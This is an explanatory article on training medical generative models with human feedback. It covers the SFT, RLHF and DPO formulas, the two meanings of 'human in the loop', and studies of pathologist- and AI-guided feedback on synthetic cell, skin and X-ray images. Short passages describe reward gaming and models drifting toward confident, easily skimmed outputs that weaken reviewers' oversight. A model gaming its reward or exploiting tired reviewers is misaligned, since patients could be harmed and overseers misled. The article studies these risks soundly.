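# Human Feedback for Improving Generative Models Where Errors Can Harm Patients

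## What is human feedback for a generative model, and what changes when errors can harm patients?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other material in response to a request. In medicine, such models answer patients' questions, draft clinic notes and radiology reports, and create synthetic medical images. Developers can improve a model with human feedback by having people judge its output and using those judgements, called training feedback, to change the model. Expert feedback comes from people qualified in the field, who in medicine are mostly physicians, and lay feedback comes from ordinary users or contractors without those qualifications.

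Researchers developed the main human feedback methods for video games and chatbots, where a poor output usually wastes a little of someone's time. In a clinic, a poor output can lead to a wrong diagnosis or a wrong drug, so some assumptions that were harmless in a chatbot can harm patients.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) so that it gives a high probability to whichever token comes next. Writing $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ for everything before it and $\theta$ for the parameters, pretraining minimises

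$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The resulting model continues text fluently but answers questions poorly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, a deadline in a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave his name and the dates of his presidency and stopped.

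That further training is called fine-tuning. It changes the parameters again, using a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Prompting means rewording the request, which leaves the parameters unchanged. *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) stresses this difference because the medical literature sometimes confuses the two.

Fine-tuning has to change what a model asserts as well as how it formats its answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Pretraining cannot make that distinction because it rewards the likely continuation, and plenty of wrong medical advice is common enough on the web to be likely.

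### Supervised fine-tuning: copying an expert's answer

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. In supervised fine-tuning a doctor writes the reply that the patient ought to get: the combination raises the risk of bleeding, so ask a pharmacist about paracetamol instead. Developers then train the model to reproduce that reply. With $x$ for the question, $y$ for the doctor's answer and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, the loss is

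$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This is the same loss used in pretraining, with one change. Lambert explains that developers mask out the question, so the model learns to write answers without learning to predict what patients ask.

The method is simple, but it needs experts who will write answers. It also shows the model only good answers, so nothing in the formula marks the cheerful "yes, ibuprofen is fine" as something to avoid. Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one, which is the practical reason developers turned to comparisons.

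### RLHF: learning a score, then pursuing it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from preference pairs. Each pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label marking the better one. In the warfarin case, the doctor sees one answer that warns about bleeding and another that calls ibuprofen a common headache remedy, and picks the one with the warning.

Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which is usually a language model altered to put out a single number, the score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a judge will prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

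$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the warning scores 3 and the reassurance scores 1, the formula predicts that judges will choose the warning about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the judge chose and $y_l$ is the one the judge rejected.

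The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 103 and 101 would predict the same 88%, so no point on the scale means "safe". Two dangerous answers still form a valid pair, and one of them still wins. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) object on similar grounds to training based on which of two responses is less harmful, because it selects only the least bad option available.

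In the second stage the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the parameters towards higher scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the answers the new model writes, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and it grows as the two models drift apart. A large $\beta$ holds the model close to its starting point and a small one lets it chase the score.

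The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the judges' ratings, and is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, a model might learn that bleeding warnings score well and attach one to every reply, whatever the patient had asked. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. But the penalty measures only distance from the starting model, so if that model already gave a wrong dose with confidence, the penalty helps to preserve the error.

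Medical work uses the same equations, sometimes with little human judgement behind them. In *PrivMedChat*, Bhujel (2026) trained a medical chatbot with RLHF while limiting what the model could reveal about any one training record. To avoid the cost of clinicians' labels, Bhujel used a real physician's reply from a dataset of consultations as the preferred answer in each pair. The rejected answer came from a general language model instructed to answer as a non-expert and to avoid a detailed differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that might explain the symptoms). This produces roughly 10,000 to 50,000 pairs, and no doctor compares the two answers in any of them. A reward model can learn from these pairs how a physician's reply differs from a deliberately vague one, but not whether the physician was right.

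### DPO: the same aim without a reward model

RLHF needs at least two models and a fair amount of engineering. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, retrains a model on preference pairs in one step.

The trick is algebraic. For any reward $r$, the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

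where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over every possible answer. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same question. The awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the model and its starting point. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the number of times likelier an answer is under the model in training than under the starting model. The loss is then

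$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right),$$

averaged over the pairs. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger where the model currently has the order wrong.

Vahdati and colleagues cite a radiology example where DPO is useful. Models that write reports from scans tend to invent comparisons with earlier examinations ("unchanged since the previous film") when there was no earlier examination. DPO can train a model to avoid this error using pairs of reports in which the preferred report omits the invented comparison and the other includes it.

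A known weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Lambert reports that in practice the probability of both often falls, with the rejected answer falling further. The lost probability shifts to other answers, possibly ones that appear nowhere in the training data. How much this matters is not well understood. In medicine, it would make the model more likely to produce text that no clinician has judged, which seems reason enough to test a DPO-trained model for more than the kinds of error in its training pairs. Lambert also finds that reinforcement learning slightly outperforms DPO in controlled comparisons, and that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

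### Two things called "human in the loop"

Medical writers often promise that AI will have a "human in the loop". The phrase has at least two meanings, and confusing them causes a good deal of misunderstanding. It can mean training feedback, as described above, or output review, in which a person checks what the model has produced before or after somebody acts on it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace this ambiguous phrase to aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an action; and machine learning, where the human supplies training data. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that the one term now covers both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. They also divide output review into gates,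 where nothing happens without a person's approval, and switches, where the system keeps running unless somebody intervenes. A radiologist who must sign a drafted report acts as a gate, while a nurse who can interrupt a chatbot's conversations with patients acts as a switch.

Medical sources use "human in the loop" both for people whose feedback helps develop a model and for people who check its outputs. The review *Clinical AI in Radiology* groups radiologists who annotate data or give feedback during development with those who edit a drafted report before it enters the patient's record. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* uses the term only for staff who review outputs and decide whether to use them. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the metaphor, argues that a real loop exists only where people's feedback improves the machine, as an extension of its training.

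Checking a model's outputs can't replace training it on human feedback, or vice versa. A radiologist can delete the same invented comparison from drafted reports every morning for a year, and the model will keep producing it unless somebody collects the deletions and trains on them. A chatbot trained on thousands of physicians' preferences can still send a patient a dangerous answer at night, when nobody is checking. A hospital told that "doctors were in the loop" needs to ask whether they helped train the model, check its outputs, or both.

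A healthcare facility may also have legal duties that human oversight during use can meet but feedback gathered earlier by the developer cannot. Articles 14 and 26(2) of the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems in use. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, takes this to require designated staff with the authority and technical means to adapt the system or switch it off.

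Training a model on reviewers' corrections appears to use scarce expertise efficiently, but it carries a risk that Mitchell and colleagues describe. A tired reviewer approves quickly and accepts a rationale because it reads fluently. If developers count that approval as success, training can push the model towards confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next reviewer even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues argue for this mechanism in AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, and they do not measure it in hospitals. But the conditions it depends on are common. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have rejected it, makes a reviewer's click of approval weaker evidence than it appears.

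### What makes a use safety-critical

A use of a model is safety-critical when its errors can do severe harm that is hard to reverse. In medicine, three other conditions often make matters worse: some errors do much more harm than others, the harm may appear late, and the person relying on the output often cannot check it. The term describes the use rather than the model, since the same language model may draft both a clinic's holiday notice and a discharge summary. Engineers who study accidents have long held this view. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues apply it to RLHF, arguing that raters judge examples of harm in isolation, while much of the harm arises from the setting in which people use the system.

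Severity is the most obvious condition. An amputation or a fatal dose can't be undone, unlike a clumsy email, which a user can ask a chatbot to rewrite. The usual practice of releasing a model, collecting complaints and fixing it later could therefore harm patients before developers correct the errors.

When some errors do much more harm than others, the training signal can also be distorted in a less obvious way. Suppose, for illustration, that missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as a needless trip to the emergency department. Sending the patient in is then the better advice whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 1%. At a chance of 2%, the advice is right, but 98 of every 100 patients who follow it will not have needed it. Training on those patients' ratings would teach the model to stop giving it. Expert comparisons made in advance avoid this problem, but an ordinary preference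 pair records only which answer won, not by how much. Standard DPO gives every pair equal weight, so a choice between a lethal answer and a safe one counts as much as a choice between two phrasings.

An error in a model's output may not harm a patient until long after a rater has reviewed it. If a generated summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, it can still read well, and the rater may not notice the omission. Months later, another doctor might rely on the summary and prescribe penicillin. A rater can catch the omission when the summary is written only by checking the summary against the full record.

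Another difficulty is that the user may be unable to check the answer. Someone who asks for a poem about a dog can tell whether the poem is any good, but a patient on warfarin asks a question because they don't know the answer, so lay approval mostly measures how convincing the answer sounds. In one experiment that Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite, raters judged answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Using clinicians as raters only partly solves the problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* notes that clinicians cannot always interpret or verify these systems' recommendations either, and a doctor reading a summary of a 200-page record is in much the same position as the patient unless they have time to open the record.

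### Where the methods came from

None of these conditions held when the methods began. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* how they used human feedback to teach programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors without special expertise compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per comparison. Feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions was enough, and about an hour of it taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method was meant for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour even if they cannot demonstrate it. People can recognise a backflip by watching it, but they cannot tell that a dose is safe just by looking. The researchers still allowed for rater error by assuming in the reward model a 10% chance that any given response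 was random.

Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to general-purpose language models at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning. They also ranked outputs, four to nine at a time, to train a reward model on about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons. Raters preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the pretrained GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

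Two of the team's decisions need reconsidering when errors can harm patients. During training they prioritized helpfulness to the user, and they asked raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. They also initially asked whether each output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how people would use the text. Dropping it was reasonable for a general assistant, but the developer of a tool that drafts discharge summaries knows much more about who will read the text and what they will do next. That makes the question easier to answer and the decision to drop it much harder to justify.

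The three-step recipe of 2022 is now out of date. According to Lambert, leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training, in which RLHF is used alongside newer methods that reward answers a program can verify, as in mathematics. Programs can't verify much of medical writing this way, so human judgement remains central. Experts can also judge generated medical images. In an early example from 2023, researchers used feedback from pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from cells and tissue, to improve an image generator.

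## How has expert feedback improved models that draw medical images?

*Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback* (Sun, Butte and colleagues, 2023) showed that a few thousand quick judgments from a pathologist made a model's images of single bone marrow cells far more believable to a specialist and more useful for training other software. Later projects have tried to get the same benefit with less of the expert's time. By 2026, one of them had left physicians out of the training and asked them only to rank the finished images.

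Researchers make synthetic cell images mostly to train classifiers, programs that sort real images by cell type or disease, when real examples are scarce or privacy rules prevent hospitals from sharing them. Errors in the synthetic images can therefore affect patients indirectly. If the generator draws neutrophils (a common white blood cell) with the wrong nucleus, a classifier trained on those images may misidentify neutrophils in a real sample. Such mistakes could affect the diagnosis of blood cancers, because sorting cells by type is a key step in it.

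### A pathologist's verdict on 3,936 cells

Sun and colleagues used a diffusion model, a common type of image generator. During training, developers add random noise to real images and the model learns to remove it. To draw a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Sun and colleagues' model also takes a cell type as input, so a user can ask for a basophil or a monocyte.

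The training set had only 2,048 real images, 128 for each of 16 cell types, at 64 by 64 pixels. The team set aside another 32 per type for testing. With so few examples, a model can learn the general look of a stained cell but miss the details that distinguish one type from another. Standard automatic scores, which measure how closely synthetic images resemble real ones, don't detect this. Sun and colleagues show eight images that scored well on such measures but were biologically wrong, including a neutrophil whose nucleus had the wrong shape and a red blood cell that wasn't red enough.

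A pathologist inspected 3,936 synthetic images against seven criteria: the size of the cell, the shape and size of its nucleus, the ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus), the colour and consistency of the cytoplasm, the pattern of the chromatin (the packed DNA inside the nucleus), inclusions, and granules. The pathologist rejected an image as implausible if it failed any criterion, which ruled out 62% of the images overall and 86% of the basophils.

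To save time, the pathologist recorded only a yes-or-no verdict on each image, not which criterion it failed. The labels therefore don't distinguish a cell with a misshapen nucleus from one that is slightly too dark. But unlike a preference pair, a yes-or-no verdict lets the pathologist reject both images when both are bad.

### From verdicts to a training signal

Sun and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict the pathologist's verdicts. It takes an image $x$ and the cell type $c$ that the image should show, and outputs a score $\Gamma_\phi(x,c)$, where $\phi$ is the model's parameters. They trained it on two sets of images together. The set $\mathcal{D}_s$ held the synthetic images with the pathologist's labels. The set $\mathcal{D}_r$ held real images, each paired with a cell type picked at random by a computer. An image in this set was labeled plausible if the random type matched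 the true one, and implausible otherwise. With 16 types to pick from, about 15 in 16 of these real images had the wrong type. The pathologist did not have to label them, and they gave the reward model examples of realistic cells that were the wrong type, such as a monocyte paired with the label "basophil".

The reward model's loss is the squared gap between score and label $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \sum_{\mathcal{D}_s}\big(y - \Gamma_\phi(x,c)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{\mathcal{D}_r}\big(y - \Gamma_\phi(x,c)\big)^2,$$

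where $\lambda$ sets how much the real images count. The team then retrained the generator by reward-weighted fine-tuning, which uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}\big[-\Gamma_\phi(x,c)\,\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big].$$

Here $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ is the probability that the generator draws image $x$ when the user asks for type $c$. The first term is ordinary training on the model's own images, with each image weighted in proportion to its score. The second term is ordinary training on real images, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

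As printed, these equations would train the generator to draw worse cells, the opposite of what the team intended. The paper defines a label of 1 as implausible, so a reward model fitted to those labels gives its highest scores to the worst cells, and the second loss then makes those cells more likely. The weight has to be a plausibility score, which requires either swapping the labels or using $1-\Gamma_\phi$ in the second loss. The appendix supports this reading by describing the output as a plausibility score, and Sun and colleagues label it the same way in a diagram of the method. The error is probably only in the notation, because the results improved.

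Reward-weighted fine-tuning is gentler than DPO because it gives a rejected image a weight near zero, so training mostly ignores it. DPO instead lowers the probability of a rejected output relative to the preferred one. The real images serve the same purpose as RLHF's KL penalty, and may serve it better because they keep the model close to pictures of actual cells rather than to its own earlier behaviour.

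### What the feedback changed

In the main test, a pathologist judged whether images were plausible, reviewing 400 from the original model and 400 from the fine-tuned one, with 25 per cell type in each set. The plausible share rose from 21% to 75% overall, but the gains varied by cell type. It rose from 16% to 100% for basophils and from 12% to only 40% for monocytes.

As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, this mainly shows that the generator learned the pathologist's preferences, because the person judging the results applied the same standard used to train the reward model. A stronger test is whether another program can learn from the images. The team trained a cell-type classifier on each set of images and tested it on the 512 real images they had set aside. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of cells classified as monocytes that really are monocytes) with recall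 (the share of real monocytes that the classifier finds).

| Images used to train the classifier | F1 on real cells |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, no feedback | 60.3 |
| Synthetic, automatic feedback | 63.5 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's labels only | 71.8 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's labels plus mislabelled real images | 75.8 |
| Real | 79.0 |

The pathologist's labels account for most of the improvement, and the mislabelled real images added another four points. The automatic feedback came from a classifier that checked only whether each cell matched its stated type. It helped a little but made the images less varied. A measure of how much of the real images' variety the synthetic set covers fell from 52.0% to 43.9%, whereas it rose to 56.7% with the pathologist's feedback. The automatic version also used a different training method, so these differences may not be due to the feedback alone.

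Real cells were still the best training material, which is unsurprising because the generator had learned from the same 2,048 images. Sun and colleagues did not test whether real and synthetic cells together beat real cells alone, which a hospital with some data of its own would want to know. Their slides also came from samples with normal-looking cells, so the results may not carry over to the abnormal cells that matter most in diagnosing leukaemia.

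The team also used feedback to teach the model a distinction missing from its training data. The original labels put all mature neutrophils in one class, but doctors often need to separate "band" neutrophils, which have a horseshoe-shaped nucleus, from "segmented" ones, whose nucleus has several lobes, because a high share of band neutrophils can point to an acute infection. A pathologist sorted examples into the two subtypes. The team then trained a second classifier on those labels and added its score to the fine-tuning loss, after which the generator could draw either subtype on request. The evidence for this part is thinner, as the appendix reports 72% accuracy at telling the subtypes apart, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common types.

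### A baseline that moved

The untuned model's starting figure of 21% is much lower than its result earlier in the study, when the pathologist labelled 3,936 images for the reward model and passed 1,484 of them (38%). Chance can't explain the drop, since it would rarely move the figure for a sample of 400 images by more than five points. The mix of cell types can't explain it either, because giving all 16 types equal weight still yields 37% for the first round. The change also varied widely by cell type. The share of plausible myelocytes, a type of immature white blood cell, fell from 51% in the first round to 8% in the second, while the share of plausible mast cells rose slightly from 34% to 40%.

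Neither the paper nor its appendix explains why the earlier figure was higher than 21%. Both rounds relied on "an expert pathologist", but Sun and colleagues do not say whether this was the same person. A second pathologist may have been stricter, or the first may have become stricter after looking at thousands of synthetic images. The comparison between 21% and 75% still holds if one person judged both sets of 400 images by the same standard. However, the share of plausible images doubled from the earlier figure, whereas it more than tripled in the published comparison.

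The ratings also call for caution because Sun and colleagues don't mention hiding from the pathologist which model produced each image, and a pathologist who knew might have rated the new model's images more generously. The classifier results are stronger evidence because they rely on real cells whose types specialists had agreed on. The shift in standards between rounds also affects anyone who reuses the reward model. It learned the first round's standard, so it would score some images as acceptable that a stricter pathologist would reject.

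### Moving the expert from images to checklists

Several later teams continued to have clinicians judge the images directly. According to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2025), the developers of MINIM, a model that generates many kinds of medical image from text, held three rounds of evaluation and trained a reward model on the clinicians' ratings. The developers' own account, *Generating synthetic medical data improves clinical applications*, reports that adding a certain proportion of synthetic images to real ones improved software for diagnosis and report writing. The bone marrow study did not make this comparison. *PrefPaint* (2025) describes a web page where doctors judge images of polyps that a model has painted in. The page shows successive versions of the model as a tree, so doctors can see how their feedback has changed it.

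These methods all require a doctor to look at the images one by one. In *Doctor Approved*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead had an AI model check images against a dermatologist's criteria. Their system, MAGIC, makes synthetic photographs of skin diseases. An experienced dermatologist wrote a checklist for each of 20 conditions, with one entry each for location, type of lesion, shape and size, colour, and texture. For erythema multiforme, for example, the lesions should look like a target, with concentric rings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, then checked the synthetic photographs against these lists while the experts supervised.

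MAGIC adds some noise to a real photograph, then removes it while steering the image toward a different disease. For example, a patch of sarcoidosis might become lupus on the same part of the body. The model makes two versions, GPT-4o scores each out of five, and a fixed rule turns the scores into feedback. The image with the higher score wins, but both lose if neither scores above two, and both win if they tie above two.

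The rule keeps the better of two bad images from winning, but it also leaves fewer pairs with a single winner. Of 1,024 pairs, both images lost in 332 and both won in 295, leaving only 397. The rule also counts all five criteria equally, though some are much more informative than others. Because MAGIC preserves the body part in the original photograph, whether an image passes on location depends largely on which photograph was used. An image could pass on location, colour and texture and win its pair despite showing the wrong type of lesion.

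Wang and colleagues trained the generator on this feedback with DPO. DPO was designed for text, and it uses the probability of each output, which is hard to calculate for a finished picture. They therefore treated every denoising step as a small choice with its own probability. If image A is preferred to image B, training makes each step towards A more likely and each step towards B less likely. This assumes that every step towards A was better than the matching step towards B. That can't always be true, but the assumption gives the model many training signals from a single pair.

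To measure the benefit, the team trained classifiers on 3,100 real photographs plus synthetic ones and tested them on another 3,100 real photographs. With ResNet18, a small classifier, accuracy across the 20 conditions rose from 29.3% to 38.3%. The same image-to-image method reached 31.5% without feedback, so feedback accounted for 6.9 points of the 9.0-point gain. With DINOv2, a stronger classifier, feedback added 4.3 points and brought accuracy to 55.0%.

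The team also tried reward-weighted fine-tuning, the method from the bone marrow study, on the same feedback. ResNet18 reached only 33.5%, and its F1 score was slightly lower than with no feedback. Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO did better because it does not need a separate reward model, which can be unstable when there are few labels.

The detail in the checklist mattered at least as much as the algorithm. With a single sentence per disease in place of the five-part lists, ResNet18 reached 32.8%, only 1.4 points above the version without feedback. GPT-4o was the judge in both cases, so most of the benefit depended on how much the dermatologist had written down. (The DINOv2 figures are no help here, because the results for the one-sentence lists repeat those for reward-weighted fine-tuning to the last digit.)

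Medical experts then checked 200 images from each version against the five-part lists. The share that met at least three of the five criteria rose from 18.5% without feedback to 55.5% with DPO. Although 44.5% of the best model's images still failed three or more criteria, that model's images made the classifiers more accurate. A better classifier is therefore weak evidence that the images are medically correct. *Technically Plausible but Clinically Misleading* (2026), a study of synthetic prostate scans, similarly argues that researchers who use patient details such as age to steer an image generator mostly evaluate technical quality or performance on a later task, and that few ask experts whether the images could mislead.

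### How much feedback an image model needs

Both the bone marrow study and MAGIC measured how the benefit grew with the amount of feedback. In the bone marrow study, a reward model trained on 10% of the labels, or about 394 images, led to a markedly better classifier, and results kept improving up to the full 3,936. In MAGIC, accuracy levelled off at around 512 pairs, or 1,024 images. Sun and colleagues give no timings, but if a pathologist took ten seconds per image, 394 labels would take a little over an hour and the full set about eleven hours.

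These numbers are small compared with the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, but the tasks are also far narrower. The bone marrow generator produces tiny images from 16 possible requests, while a chatbot has to respond to whatever people type. A new disease, stain or type of scan would probably need its own feedback. The plateau in MAGIC shows only that more feedback of the same kind stopped helping. GPT-4o won't penalise an error that the checklist leaves out, however many pairs it scores.

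Feedback also can't make up for a shortage of real images. When Wang and colleagues gave MAGIC only 310 real photographs, it raised DINOv2's accuracy from 26.5% to 37.4%. Adding 310 unlabeled photographs raised accuracy to 40.3%, but training on all 3,100 real photographs, with no synthetic images, gave 49.9%. Too many synthetic images can do harm. The team kept them to 20% of each training batch, and classifiers trained on synthetic images alone did worse than those trained on real ones.

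### Leaving physicians only the final evaluation

Chung, El Darzi and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, took clinicians out of the training. One AI model describes each real training image in words and writes a checklist for each disease. Another, MedSigLIP, scores the synthetic images. It converts pictures and text into lists of numbers, written $E(\cdot)$ below, in such a way that a picture and a description that match get similar lists. For a new image $\hat{x}$ of disease $y$, the reward is

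$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big[\cos\big(E(\hat{x}), E(\text{description})\big) + \cos\big(E(\hat{x}), E(\text{checklist})\big) + \log P(y \mid \hat{x}) + \cos\big(E(\hat{x}), E(x_{\text{real}})\big)\Big].$$

The cosine measures how similar two lists are. The first two terms reward an image for matching the detailed description and the checklist. The third rewards the image when a simple classifier confidently assigns it to the right disease, and the last rewards it for resembling the real image that the description came from. Because every term is a smooth function of the image, the training software can calculate how a small change to each of the generator's parameters would alter the reward and adjust them accordingly, without anyone having to label synthetic images.

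Doctors may have contributed more to CRAFT's checklists than its design suggests. For skin diseases, CRAFT's list nearly repeats the one MAGIC's dermatologist wrote. Both describe actinic keratosis, a lesion caused by sun damage, as a "rough, scaly patch or small crusty bump". The skin results are therefore poor evidence that an AI model can replace a dermatologist in writing the criteria. CRAFT also covers chest X-rays, microscope images of breast tissue and photographs of the retina, which MAGIC does not.

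CRAFT involved physicians only after training. Two medical doctors each ranked synthetic chest X-rays from different methods for 100 randomly chosen cases, without knowing which method had made each image. CRAFT's image ranked first in 67% of cases. Chung and colleagues present this only as supporting evidence, because it involved two raters and one type of image. The ranking also only compares CRAFT's X-rays with those from other methods, so it doesn't show whether they are good enough to train a diagnostic program.

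The remaining tests depend on AI models and classifiers. Chung and colleagues combine the four measures into a Clinical Alignment Score, calculated with a different AI model from the one that guided training, so that the generator can't score well just by exploiting the quirks of the model it was trained with. CRAFT raised the average score on all four kinds of image. The practical gains were smaller. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, CRAFT's images raised classifier accuracy from 65.6% to 66.4% on skin diseases and from 79.5% to 83.8% on breast tissue. On the same 20 skin conditions, MAGIC's feedback had added 4.3 to 6.9 points, but the comparison is rough because its classifiers started from a lower accuracy. When an outside medical AI model checked the skin images against the checklists, the pass rate rose only from 58.0% to 58.6%.

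For one comparison method in the CRAFT study, the team asked MedGemma, a medical AI model from Google, to pick the better image in 1,024 pairs for each of four image types, then trained a generator on its choices with DPO. For all four types, this generator scored lower than one given ordinary fine-tuning without feedback. MAGIC had improved considerably with the same number of pairs when GPT-4o judged them using a dermatologist's checklist. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the checklist made the difference, but the CRAFT result shows that feedback from a medical AI model is not always better than none. The same doubt applies to language models that grade medical text.

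### The worst images

The average score can rise while the worst images stay as bad as before. Chung and colleagues checked for this by setting a threshold for each type of image at the score that a quarter of real images fall below. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with CRAFT. The 10th percentile is the score that the worst tenth of the images fall below.

| Type of image | Average score | 10th percentile | Share below the bar |
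|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 0.376 → 0.417 | 0.230 → 0.234 | 54.2% → 48.7% |
| Chest X-rays | 0.354 → 0.401 | 0.279 → 0.281 | 68.9% → 60.8% |
| Breast tissue | 0.402 → 0.417 | 0.244 → 0.283 | 89.0% → 52.1% |
| Retina | 0.497 → 0.515 | 0.294 → 0.306 | 89.8% → 77.0% |

On skin photographs and chest X-rays, CRAFT improved the average at least about ten times as much as the 10th percentile, and the worst tenth of images barely improved. This pattern isn't inevitable, since on breast tissue images the 10th percentile improved more than the average. But the reward doesn't favour the worst images. Training maximises an average, so a small improvement to each of ten decent images can count as much as a large improvement to one terrible image.

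Even after CRAFT, between 49% and 77% of the synthetic images fell below a threshold that three-quarters of real images meet. The threshold somewhat favors real images, because one of the four measures compares each image with its real counterpart, and a real image compared with itself automatically gets a perfect score on that measure. The overall score is also an AI model's estimate, and no physician has confirmed that the images below the threshold are the dangerous ones.

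Chung and colleagues published three flawed chest X-rays generated by their model. The first should show an enlarged heart, but the heart's edge is too indistinct to support the diagnosis. The second has a haze at the base of the lungs that looks like fluid but lacks the curved upper edge that would confirm it. The third should show pneumonia, but the lungs are full of air with no clear patch of infection. It would still be labeled "pneumonia" in a training set, and a classifier that learned from enough images like it could start to confuse the disease with a healthy chest.

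## What kinds of feedback can clinicians give a language model?

Most of the image projects asked doctors to judge a whole picture. Clinicians can give more kinds of feedback on text, because rewriting a sentence is far easier than redrawing a cell nucleus. The table compares five forms of feedback. The effort column is a rough ordering, since few teams publish how long their clinicians took.

| Form | Clinician's effort | What the model learns | What it misses |
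|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a model answer | High: compose the whole text | To reproduce that answer | Which parts matter most, and what a bad answer looks like |
| Choosing between two answers | Low: read both and pick one | To favour the winner over the loser | The reason for the choice, and whether either answer was safe |
| Rating on scales | Moderate: one score per criterion | Which quality is poor, and how poor | Where in the text the fault lies |
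| Correcting a draft | Low if the draft has few errors | Which words to keep, add and drop | Whether a change fixed an error or suited a taste |
| Judging each step | High: score every step | Where the reasoning went wrong | Faults outside the listed steps |

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that his chest has felt tight for an hour and his left arm aches, and asks whether it could be indigestion. The model drafts this reply: "I'm sorry you're feeling unwell. Chest tightness can come from indigestion, a strained muscle or a heart problem. Rest, avoid heavy meals, and see your doctor this week if it continues." The reply is polite and mostly right, but it doesn't tell him to call an ambulance, even though these symptoms could mean a heart attack.

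### Writing, choosing and rating

If a doctor writes the reply from scratch, it contains the emergency advice along with several dozen other words. Supervised fine-tuning gives every word equal weight, so "ambulance" counts no more than "sorry". Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) criticise this weighting in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* because it makes an invented fact and a grammatical slip contribute equally to the loss.

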